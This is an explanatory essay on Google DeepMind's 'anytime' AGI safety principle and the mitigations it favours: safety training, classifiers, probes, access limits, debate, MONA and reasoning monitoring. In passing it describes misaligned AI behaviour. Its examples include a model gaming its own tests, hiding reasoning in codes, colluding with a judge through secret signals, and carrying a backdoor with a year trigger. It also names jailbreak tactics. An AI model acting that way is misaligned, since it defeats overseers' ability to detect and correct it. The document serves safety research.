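# Requiring AI safety mitigations that can be deployed at short notice

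## What is the principle, and what assumptions does it rest on?

An "anytime" approach to AI safety is a set of protective measures that a developer could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. The term comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which uses it to describe a plan for preventing the gravest harms from very capable AI. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and some safety research could take many years to produce results. The plan is meant to work even if there is not enough time for that research.

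### Basic terms

The systems in question are called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the paper in April 2025, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and wrote that it could arrive within the coming years. For the paper itself, Shah and colleagues use a stricter level, which requires a system to perform at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and "short timelines" means arrival before the end of the 2020s, which leaves about three years as of the end of 2026.

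Developers build today's leading models in a fairly standard sequence called the development pipeline. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Further training on examples and graded answers then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. The developer tests the model, releases it through an app or a programming interface, and monitors how people use it. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

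A mitigation is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Developers can apply mitigations at any stage of the pipeline, such as by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running a separate filter over its answers, limiting its riskier abilities to vetted customers, or protecting its weights from theft.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Misuse means a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for example to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that hacks into a ticketing system to get its user cinema seats that other people already hold. Shah and colleagues leave aside honest mistakes, which ordinary engineering practice can reduce,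 and harms that arise from interactions among many people, firms and systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues also consider only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and leave it to society to decide exactly where that begins. For most risks of a new technology they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing in stages, watching for trouble, then fixing what goes wrong. That policy is inadequate when even the first incident may be intolerable. They compare this situation to that of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to establish by calculation that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere. But measures designed before a danger appears rest on little evidence, and may turn out to be unnecessary or even counterproductive. As a compromise, they work now on the risks they can foresee and defer more speculative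 ones, such as those peculiar to superintelligence, until there is more evidence.

### An older meaning of "anytime"

The word "anytime" already had a technical meaning in computer science. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) coined "anytime algorithms" for procedures that can be stopped at any moment and still return an answer, which improves the longer they run. Its example is a robot that has to classify objects arriving at irregular intervals on a conveyor belt before each one reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a right answer is useless once the object has gone. If the robot always has a provisional best guess, it can keep improving that guess until it has to act.

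The alternative is what Dean and Boddy call one-shot improvement, where a procedure has zero value until it has run for some fixed time τ, and its full value from then on. If a classifier needs eight seconds and the belt allows seven, the robot gets nothing. One-shot procedures do well when the available time varies little, because a designer can tune them to the average. They also do well when a nearly optimal answer takes little time compared with what is usually available. When the available time varies a lot, gradual improvement tends to do better. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, lists signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and the control of mobile robots as fields where gradual improvement matters, because computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the cost.

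AI safety is similar because its deadline is also unknown. A research programme that yields nothing usable until it is complete behaves like a one-shot procedure. Relying on such a programme would be sensible if everyone knew when AGI was coming and the date was far enough off, but wide uncertainty about the date counts against relying on it alone. An intermediate case is a procedure whose running time the user must fix at the start. Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, showed how to run such procedures in sequence so that the whole becomes interruptible. The research counterpart would be a series of projects that each end in something usable.

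The analogy is weakest on the speed of reaction. For most of their analysis, Dean and Boddy assume that acting takes no time once the robot has decided; it only has to press a button. They warn that dropping this assumption can make the planning problem "arbitrarily complex". With safety measures, most of the work comes after the decision, when someone has to build the measure, test it against the model and deploy it to a very large number of users.

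Safety measures also do not reliably improve with time, unlike the answers of an anytime algorithm. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author and Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, gave an example in a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not the company. Two or three years earlier, people in the field had liked the idea of adding more writing about AI safety to pretraining data, so that models would be better at helping with the research. By the time of the interview, opinion had shifted towards filtering such writing out, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or give it details of the safeguards it would face. A developer that had prepared to add the writing would have had the wrong measure ready.

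### How Google DeepMind states the principle

Shah and colleagues base the principle on a trade-off. Some safety approaches could offer more robust and general guarantees, grounded in theory, but may not be ready in time. Others are ad hoc and empirical, and will be ready sooner "but with rough edges". Shah and colleagues choose the second kind for their main approach because AGI might come by 2030, and they want it to be "possible to quickly implement the mitigations if it becomes necessary". They therefore focus on "mitigations that can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline" (ML is machine learning). The principle applies to one developer's central plan, and they also consider slower research worth funding.

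The paper derives the principle in two ways, one of which starts from timelines. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely, and the early ones are plausible. Safety research ranges from measures that developers could apply whenever necessary to foundational work that might take many years but might eventually provide greater safety. If AGI comes early, the foundational work will not be finished, so leading developers need a plan made up of measures they can deploy quickly, whatever else they or others pursue. For this argument to hold, AGI before 2030 doesn't have to be the most likely outcome, only likely enough that having no plan for it would be reckless.

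The other derivation starts from how developers will build AGI. Shah and colleagues think the current way of building AI is the most plausible route to highly capable systems, and conclude that they must be prepared for such systems to emerge from it. Here they describe the anytime approach as one that "could be put into place at any point". They add the practical reason that nobody can design effective protection against a technology without some model of what it will look like.

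Each derivation needs the other. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a reason to have safeguards ready, but it does not determine which ones. Safeguards made for today's models would be of little use if AGI came next year from a wholly new method. Preparing safeguards that fit the current pipeline also requires assuming that current methods will continue. That is easier to assume about the near future, because a rival method would need time to catch up. Shah and colleagues expect it to hold for longer, but they argue for it over about five years, to 2030, the same period they use to define short timelines. The case for the principle is therefore strongest if AGI arrives soon. It weakens for later dates, when rival methods have had time to mature and slow research has had time to finish.

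### The five assumptions

**The current paradigm continues.** Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as AI development that relies on increasing computation and data, on learning and search to turn these into abilities, and on algorithms that use them more efficiently. They include tools that let a model run as an agent. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the amount a language model needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Shah and colleagues rely on an analysis of power supply, chips, data and processing delays that found nothing to prevent a training run in 2030 some 10,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They know of no mature rival paradigm, and any rival would start far behind in investment and trained people. However, they note that as computation costs rise,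 so does the reward for finding a cheaper method.

They also set out what would follow if they were wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalled before AI became dangerous, much of the research would lose its relevance, but the risk would recede too, so the approach would "fail relatively gracefully". It would be far more serious if a new paradigm displaced the current one. They write that many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and that they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. A developer could have every measure in the paper ready to deploy at short notice and find that they were designed for the wrong kind of system, while the danger was still as great.

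Smaller changes could also weaken some safeguards. The paradigm is defined broadly enough to include new architectures and training methods, but some safeguards depend on details of the current ones. Shah told 80,000 Hours that monitoring a model's written reasoning works partly because of how current networks process information, and guessed that the method would last another four or five years.

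**There is no human ceiling.** Shah and colleagues see no reason why AI should stop improving once it equals the best humans. It passed them long ago in chess, where the top program was rated 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882. It later passed them in Go and in predicting protein structures, and systems have meanwhile become more general. People have trouble supervising work they cannot follow, so quick measures that relied on human reviewers alone might be easy to set up but fail when they were needed. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI systems to help with oversight, and eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work of AI safety. This conflicts slightly with the demand for readiness, since some of that help has to come from models that do not exist yet.

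**Timelines are uncertain.** The evidence is the spread among forecasts gathered by late 2024. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median date for AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's at 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Surveys of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. One forecast, based only on comparable cases and not on the specifics of AI, gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036. By contrast, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 at 80% in October 2024, up from 26% in May 2020.

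These forecasters were predicting different things, so averaging their answers would not yield a meaningful probability of AGI by 2030. Past predictions also give little reason to trust such forecasts. Shah and colleagues cite a study of 95 older predictions in which the experts contradicted one another and did not differ noticeably from non-experts. But the principle requires only that nobody can safely rule out an early date, and a mixed set of forecasts is enough to support that. The predicted dates also moved closer when the same forecasters made new predictions or the same surveys were repeated.

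**Progress may accelerate.** If AI systems can do AI research, their work produces better systems, which do more research. Shah and colleagues examine this loop with a growth model from economics. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and I for research effort. The model gives the proportional growth of A as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where λ measures how far extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and θ is a constant. Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of computers, c. Effort becomes I = cA, and substitution gives

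dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, the exponent is above 1 and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. In computer chess, the field with the best data, researchers estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In computer vision and several other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model overstates growth by ignoring the need for large experiments and understates it by holding the stock of computers fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible.

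That is enough to affect the plan, because a developer in such a phase might have very little calendar time between noticing a problem and needing the remedy. The paper calls for an anytime approach that responds to early signs of acceleration, and for using AI to speed up safety work too. This argument for haste would hold even if AGI were decades away, because acceleration would shorten the time between one stage of progress and the next.

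**Progress is approximately continuous.** Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research effort. They do not assume that progress is smooth over calendar time, since acceleration might compress a great deal of it into a short period. Continuity lets developers test safeguards on each generation of models and correct what fails. The safeguards then need to cope only with the next few steps of scaling, not with arbitrarily powerful systems. Shah's team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, according to remarks reproduced in the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*.

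The evidence for continuity is good for broad measures of ability and more mixed for narrow ones. One study found that researchers could predict scores on two wide-ranging benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. In another, researchers predicted average performance over 17 tasks to within one point, from models that used a twentieth of the computation. Sudden gains happen on single tasks, but researchers who searched for cases in which a model went from chance to more than 90% in one step found only a few. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in computation.

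Two gaps remain. First, someone outside the laboratory might discover a technique that draws much more ability out of a model already on the market, giving users capabilities that no one had tested for safety. The paper calls this possibility "potentially destabilizing". Second, continuity concerns a model's abilities, not its inclinations. Shah said in the interview that a model's tendency to misbehave could change significantly from one version to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have big effects. Misalignment could therefore appear abruptly even while abilities grew steadily.

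### Three tests of readiness

A developer that describes a mitigation as ready might mean any of these things:

- Pipeline fit: the measure works with the way developers now train, test, release and monitor their models.
- Advance preparation: the developer has already built the measure and tested it.
- Timely activation: the developer can have the measure running within the warning time, which is the time between the first reliable sign of a dangerous capability and the moment when people need the protection.

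A safeguard can fit a developer's pipeline and still arrive too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter that fits the pipeline takes ten weeks to build, four weeks to test and one day to switch on, and that the warning time is six weeks. If the developer starts work when the warning comes, the filter will be ready about eight weeks late. If the filter already exists and has passed its tests, it will be ready with more than five weeks to spare. The time from the decision to a working safeguard is the deployment lag, and building and testing in advance shortens it.

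Shah and colleagues aim for quick implementation, which seems to mean that mitigations can be activated in time. However, they select techniques by how easily they can be applied to the current pipeline. This rule achieves the aim only if whatever fits the pipeline can also go live quickly. They do not defend that assumption when they set out the principle, and they give no limit in days or months that a measure would have to meet, so the principle as worded ensures only that techniques fit the pipeline.

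The paper describes advance preparation as something developers could do, but it doesn't require them to have the measures built. Where developers can anticipate a capability, they "can build up testing and control infrastructure in advance", and they can use their forecasts to schedule the preparation of measures against misuse. Shah and colleagues call the paper "a roadmap rather than a solution", and they describe interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as too young a field to have produced the safety uses they hope for. Such techniques can be compatible with today's models and still be some way from ready for use.

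Shah's own account of the work is the best evidence that pipeline fit does not bring speed. A version of Gemini, Google's main family of models, is a single set of weights that has to meet about a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running fast in many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with the other requirements. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether this would make it hard to respond quickly to a new safety concern. Shah replied that to some extent it did, because each safety improvement took so long that the company could work on only a few of the many possible ones at any given time. In his summary, Wiblin writes that the team's bottleneck used to be ideas and is now implementation.

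The delay varies by measure. Filters outside the model are much easier to update, Shah said, and Google DeepMind mostly relies on such tools when a problem shows up in a released product. Filters can't fix some problems, though, and for those the developer may have to change the weights. Further training fits the current pipeline about as well as any measure can, but it changes the weights, which Shah described as the most constrained part of the system.

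## Which safety techniques does the principle favour?

Shah and colleagues favour some techniques that change the model's weights and others that add checks around the model. The checks are usually faster to switch on.

### Training the model

Safety training follows pretraining and aims to produce a model that refuses dangerous requests but still helps with ordinary ones. The simplest method needs no training and consists of adding a rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. It works better to train the model on a mixture of safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones.

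The training data consists of demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations are answers for the model to imitate, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. Each comparison pairs a harmless answer with a harmful one and labels the harmless one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these labels, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation trains the main model on the comparisons without using a reward model.

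This training is already a routine part of building a model, but its effect seems shallow. Research that Shah and colleagues cite found that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few word fragments of an answer. That leaves room for jailbreaks, prompts that get round the training. A user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, hide the request inside a maths problem, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying.

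Robust training is meant to close such gaps. The developer searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, trains it to behave well on them, then searches again. For misalignment, the developer looks for rare situations in which a normally well-behaved model would act against the developer's intent. Having people examine enough of these situations would cost too much, so a cheaper AI system acts as judge. Other models write new and difficult inputs, the judge scores the main model's behaviour on each, and cases with uncertain scores go to stronger oversight. The developer then trains the main model on the results.

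A deceptive model could still escape detection by misbehaving only when it sees something the developer cannot produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Factors are easy to check by multiplying, but finding them may take an infeasible amount of computation. Developers might get around this by directly altering the model's internal state to imitate the state that such an input would cause. When bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the behaviour from the judge, so Shah and colleagues advise developers to check a model with different tools from those they used to train it.

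Both kinds of training fit the standard process, but neither lets a developer repair a model quickly. Shah and colleagues treat this as an open problem, and would like ways to patch a particular failure in a finished model "at very short notice" and to predict what else the patch might break.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier here is a separate model that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is harmful. The developer builds one by collecting labelled examples, training a small language model on them and choosing the score above which the system acts. The classifier can examine the request, the draft answer before the user sees it, or the same person's earlier conversations. If the score is too high, the system can end the conversation, insert an instruction to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model. Switching models lets the developer keep learning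 how attackers work, provided the weaker model couldn't cause serious harm and the attacker doesn't react to the switch.

A probe does a similar job from inside the main model. As the network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode what the network has picked up so far. The developer runs labelled conversations through the model, records the activations and fits a small formula that predicts the label from them. The simplest version is

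p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and p is the estimated probability of harm. This takes very little computation, because the main model has already done the work of reading the text.

Probes are also easy to retrain, and the developer can make them stricter or more lenient while the product is running. Custom classifiers take longer to build and cost more to run, but can capture more complicated distinctions. However, a probe finds whatever pattern goes along with the label. If all the harmful training examples happened to be about chemistry, the probe might just detect chemistry. Activations also depend on the weights, so a developer would need to retest the probe, and perhaps refit it, whenever the weights changed.

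Shah and colleagues recommend combining such tools, partly to save money. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes a small share of cases to a better one. As an illustration, suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A cheap classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The flagged requests go to a more expensive classifier with the same two rates, and people review those that the second classifier also flags.

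| Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap classifier | 95 | 99,999 |
| Flagged by both and sent to people | about 90 | about 1,000 |

People have about 1,090 cases to read, and roughly one in twelve is harmful. With only the cheap classifier, they would have had more than 100,000 to read, of which about one in a thousand would be harmful. The second classifier runs on only 1% of the traffic, so it could cost a hundred times as much per request as the first and only double the total bill.

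About ten harmful requests get through. The first-stage classifier misses five of them, and no later stage can recover those, so Shah and colleagues want the first stage to catch nearly everything, even if it raises many false alarms. If the developer lowered the first stage's threshold so that it caught 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, human reviewers would receive about 5,090 cases, 94 of them harmful. They would read about 4,000 extra cases to find about four more harmful requests.

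The calculation assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on the cases it receives as it would be on ordinary traffic. It may be less accurate, because those cases include all the harmless requests that the first classifier wrongly flagged. If both tend to make mistakes on the same requests, people will have far more than 1,000 false alarms to read. A chain also gives up some detection to save money, because a request must be flagged at every stage before it reaches a person. A developer could instead run both classifiers on every request and act on either alarm. If their errors were unrelated, that would catch 99.75% of harmful requests and flag almost 200,000 harmless ones. None of these percentages accounts for an attacker who rewords a blocked request and tries again.

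Developers can use the same arrangement to watch for misalignment, with the monitor checking an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. Dragan and colleagues stress that the monitor has to detect when it can't tell whether an action is safe, so that it can reject the action or flag it for review. Rejection alone is sometimes dangerous, because a system that stops a self-driving agent from steering into a wall still has to steer the car somewhere else. One option is to have the model propose several actions and carry out the least suspicious. If they all look suspicious, the developer has more reason to investigate the model.

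### Restricting access

The developer applies access restrictions when it releases a model. It first decides which uses, such as defensive security research, justify access to a dangerous ability. Applicants then describe their intended use, and the developer checks who they are. Shah and colleagues suggest asking for government identification, consulting lists of known terrorists and looking at the applicant's past requests. After approval, the developer watches for signs that someone else has taken over the account or that its use no longer matches the stated purpose.

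The developer also has to separate the restricted ability from the rest of the model. It might run two versions, a public one with the ability suppressed and another that approved users reach through a secured connection. Suppression is still unreliable, and researchers dispute whether current "unlearning" methods remove knowledge or only make it harder to reach. Alternatively, the developer can offer everyone the same model and check permissions only when a request involves the restricted ability. A jailbreak that only stops the model from refusing would not get past that check.

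A company that already serves its model through its own interface could restrict access to a small group almost at once, though everyone else would lose the model's harmless abilities too. Finer restrictions need policies, reviewers and identity checks, which take time to set up. Shah and colleagues describe this kind of access control as relatively new in the AI industry. All these restrictions depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because anyone who stole them could use the model without the company's approval.

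### Overseeing work that people cannot check

All the training methods above need someone, or something, to tell good behaviour from bad, which becomes difficult once a model knows more than its supervisors. Dragan and colleagues give the example of the program AlphaGo's move 37 in a game of Go. Even expert players did not realise at first how good it was. Amplified oversight is a family of methods for giving feedback on such outputs. The aim is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect.

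Shah and colleagues plan to put most of their effort into debate, one member of this family. One copy of a model gives an answer, and a second copy looks for flaws in it. The two take turns arguing before a judge, either a person or another AI system. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner's behaviour. If an AI drafted a contract of several thousand pages, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. But if the second copy points to a few lines as faulty, a person can quickly check whether it is right. Over many rounds, the model should learn to give answers that stand up to criticism from an opponent as capable as itself.

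Some theory supports this hope. The possible arguments about a question branch at every turn, so a debate of ten turns with ten possible moves at each could go 10 billion ways. The judge follows only one of these debates, but a good debater has to be ready for all of them. Under ideal play, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

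Debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to refute one, and nobody has shown that this holds in practice. A dishonest debater might assert something in one line of argument and deny it in another. Cross-examination deals with this by letting a debater wipe the opponent's memory of the debate, ask whether a claim is true, and bring the answer back into the argument, where any contradiction counts against the opponent.

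Obfuscated arguments are harder to counter. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with a hundred smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of guessing which claim is false. Shah and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Debate sometimes helped the judge when only the debaters could read the full text under discussion. When the judge had the same information, debate did not do significantly better than asking the weaker AI judge directly. The experimenters' main difficulty is imitating a gap in ability that does not yet exist. Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters only an advantage in knowledge, whereas a future AI might also reason better than its judge. A much weaker AI judge, on the other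 hand, may not follow the arguments well enough to give useful feedback.

In a discussion of the paper on an online forum for alignment researchers, a reader objected that debate assumes what it is meant to produce, because it works only if someone can already give the debaters or the judge the goal of finding the truth. A co-author replied that the debaters need no such goal, because the rules are meant to make honesty a winning strategy. The theorems assume that the models are capable enough, but do not assume good intentions. The co-author also cautioned that many of the theorems show that honesty is *a* winning strategy without showing that it is the only one, and that actual training may not find the behaviour the theory predicts.

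The author agreed that the judge needs to want the truth, and saw nothing wrong with assuming that it does. The reader accepted this for human judges but thought it a wild assumption for AI ones. This objection is stronger, because the plan relies on AI to judge the cases that people don't have time for. Shah and colleagues propose using the previous generation of AI, already aligned, to judge the next. The reader answered that no fully aligned model exists, and that each generation would be at best as well aligned as the one before. The author thought alignment could get better or worse with each generation, since a more capable model might also be better at finding the situations in which its successor needs training.

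The paper also proposes defences against a misaligned judge. Such a judge could let another model misbehave only by overlooking the bad behaviour reliably, since reporting it even half the time would expose it. Developers can therefore plant artificial examples of bad behaviour among the real cases and check whether the judge reports them. They can also reword the other model's output before the judge sees it, which makes it harder for the two to pass secret signals. The planted examples fail as a test if the judge can tell them from real cases, and the proposal to use the previous generation assumes that an earlier model was aligned by some other means. The reply therefore answers the objection about debaters, but debate with AI judges still needs a trustworthy model to start from.

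### Designs that are easier to supervise

Another approach is to train a model so that it has less reason to cheat, even where nobody would notice. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval, does this by changing what the model receives credit for during reinforcement learning. Consider an AI agent that first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training the agent learns from the total reward that follows each step t,

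G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. If the agent writes feeble tests, its program passes easily, and the later reward reinforces the feeble tests. In the simplest form of MONA, the agent learns from

G_t = r_t + a_t

where a_t is an overseer's approval of the step, based on how useful it looks for the longer task. Whether the program later passes no longer affects the reward for writing the tests. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick, because feeble tests earn little approval simply by looking less useful than thorough ones.

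An agent trained with MONA will not learn to follow a good long-term plan that looks pointless to the overseer. A very capable agent could also learn to win approval it does not deserve, though it would have less room for elaborate schemes. Most designs that limit how hard or how far ahead an AI optimises had never been tried on frontier systems, and Shah and colleagues name MONA as the exception. Dragan and colleagues describe it as the first demonstration that short-term optimisation makes large language models safer. But developers have to build MONA into the training run, so they cannot use it to respond quickly to a problem in a model already in use.

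Monitoring a model's reasoning requires less new technology. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, because this improves their performance. A second model can read that text and flag problems, such as a plan to cheat on a task. In one experiment, this caught far more cheating than monitoring the model's actions alone. The reasoning tends to be readable by default because models learn from a great deal of human writing, so developers mostly need to keep it readable.

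A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to conceal it, perhaps in a code that looks like ordinary text. Rewording the reasoning partway through disrupts simple codes but may not defeat more advanced ones. Models may also become cheaper or more capable if they reason in activations instead of words, and a developer would then have to give up those gains to keep the reasoning in text. A company that had already switched to such a design might need to train a new model to get readable reasoning back.

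### Fit and maturity

The three tests from the previous section separate these techniques quite clearly. The assessments below are based on the paper's April 2025 description of each technique.

| Technique | Where it attaches | Fits the pipeline? | Built and tested in advance? | Quick to activate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | After pretraining | Yes | Yes | No, apart from system-prompt rules |
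| Robust training | After pretraining | Yes | In part, mainly against jailbreaks | No |
| Classifiers | Use | Yes | Yes, for misuse | Yes, once built |
| Probes | Use | Yes | In part | Yes, once built |
| Access restrictions | Release and use | Yes | In part | Yes for a blanket limit, no for vetting |
| Debate | After pretraining, and audits in use | Yes, in outline | No | No |
| MONA | Reinforcement learning | Yes, with a changed reward | In part | No |
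| Readable reasoning | Training and use | Yes | In part | Already present, but slow to restore |

All eight techniques fit the pipeline. Only classifiers pass all three tests, and only for misuse and if the developer has built them beforehand, though probes come close. The techniques that would do most to make the model itself trustworthy are the slowest to apply, and debate was still a research project. This confirms that the principle selects techniques for their fit with the pipeline, not for their maturity.

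Interpretability, which Shah and colleagues call "still quite nascent", is a similar case. They hope it will eventually reveal models that only pretend to be aligned, and show whether a model's written reasoning reflects what the network is doing. Probes, which come from the same field, are already useful because mistakes are acceptable in a first monitor that takes little compute. A developer needs much more certainty to decide whether a model is safe to release, and interpretability seemed very far from providing it.

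The paper includes immature work partly because of how its authors chose research areas. They gave priority to areas with empirical support and also to areas that "appear necessary for risk reduction". The second criterion lets in techniques that nobody could deploy at short notice. It is still sensible for a research agenda, because if people will one day need to supervise systems that know more than they do, somebody has to work on the problem now.

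### Hobbhahn's minimum list

Hobbhahn (2025), of the non-profit safety organisation Apollo Research, ranked priorities differently under a similar constraint. In *What’s the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. AGI here meant an AI that could replace a top researcher at such a company. At a minimum, the company would have to keep the model's weights secure and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not successfully working against its developers.

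The plan assumes no breakthroughs, so developers would have only improved versions of their existing tools, and AGI would come from the same general kind of model. The first layer of measures, which Hobbhahn considered indispensable, consists of readable and faithful reasoning, close monitoring, control methods that would work even if the reasoning became unreadable, a better understanding of how models scheme, thorough evaluations and strong security. The second layer includes better alignment training, continued work on interpretability and on overseeing superhuman systems, greater openness about safety plans and a stronger safety culture.

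Much of Hobbhahn's plan overlaps with the paper by Shah and colleagues. Both plans build on the current paradigm, combine several imperfect defences and prepare for the possibility that training has failed to produce an aligned model. They differ most on oversight research. Shah and colleagues make amplified oversight part of their first line of defence against misalignment. Hobbhahn wanted that research to continue but thought that "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet" if time was short. Hobbhahn's position applies the readiness tests more strictly, since it excludes from the minimum any method that still needs a breakthrough.

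Hobbhahn would build the main defence on readable reasoning for as long as it lasted, whereas Shah and colleagues treat it as one of several designs that strengthen the main defences. To keep reasoning readable, Hobbhahn's plan would have developers accept running costs up to twice as high for ordinary uses and up to five times as high for high-stakes ones. Hobbhahn admitted that this might conflict with the plan's premise, because a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay. Hobbhahn meant the post as a rough sketch to provoke better plans, and it doesn't estimate the total risk or how much each measure would reduce it.

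Its remarks on preparation are more specific than the paper's. Probes take almost no compute to run, but Hobbhahn thought that nobody had tried very hard to make them work in practice, and he wanted every AI company to have a full team building and adjusting monitors. Security would take even longer, and a company probably couldn't put the strictest recommended protections in place within two or three years. Some of the measures it would need once AI began to automate its research might take years to develop, so to have them in time it would need to start before they seemed necessary.

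## Which research does it leave out, and how firmly?

Shah and colleagues name agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods as fields their approach leaves out. Researchers in these fields want stronger assurance than the measures described so far could give, but cannot yet provide it for a frontier model. The exclusion is fairly mild. Shah and colleagues keep the fields out of the company's main plan but call them worth investing in, and would like to include more of this work once there is enough evidence that it helps.

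### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have a goal, hold beliefs about the world and choose actions based on both. Most of the theory concerns idealised agents rather than existing AI models.

One of its problems is the ontological crisis. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and if the agent learns enough to replace that model, the new one may not include those things. Imagine an AI built on eighteenth-century physics, which treated heat as a fluid, whose goal is to keep as much of that fluid as possible inside a house. It then discovers that heat is the motion of molecules, so there is no fluid to keep. It could switch to maximising the average speed of the molecules, the total energy in the building, or something stranger. A person would see that the point was to keep the occupants comfortable, but the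 goal as written doesn't include that information.

A solution would be a rule for translating goals from an old world model into a new one, with a proof that the translation preserves what the designers meant. Developers could then let a system keep learning after release with less reason to fear that its goals would change along with its concepts.

Progress in agent foundations is slow partly because researchers have to find the right definitions before they can prove anything useful. They would then have to connect the theory to neural networks. In the theory's idealised setting, a goal is an explicit formula, whereas whatever goals a language model has are spread across billions of weights, and nobody can reliably read them out. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 to work largely on alignment theory, expects that developers could use some ideas from agent foundations sooner by combining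 them with oversight methods for existing language models.

### The science of deep learning

Developers know how to train a neural network, but they can't predict in much detail what it will learn. The science of deep learning is the study of why training produces the behaviour it does. For safety, the most important part is generalisation, meaning how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

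Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained coding models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models kept doing this after standard training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A developer who didn't know about the trigger might have tested such a model for a long time and seen nothing wrong.

Many settings of a model's weights can fit the same training data about equally well, and some of the resulting models may behave badly in situations the data don't cover. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how training ends up at one setting and not another. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, today's optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which solution they will reach. The Stanford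 team is testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a meaningful scale, researchers could estimate in advance what kind of solution training is likely to produce, and perhaps steer it away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones.

With a very complete theory of deep learning, some alignment problems would disappear, Resolution argues, because researchers could rule out certain outcomes just by examining the training data and the training process. Resolution itself is aiming for something more modest, called an asymptotic guarantee. Let P(n) be the probability of unsafe behaviour after an amount of training n, and let ε be the highest probability that people would tolerate. The guarantee is that there is some amount N for which

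P(n) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ N

Such a theorem could be true but of little practical use, since N might be larger than any training run a company could afford. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to prove them for neural networks. It intends to make assumptions about the training process, prove that methods such as debate would be safe under those assumptions, and bring real training as close to them as possible.

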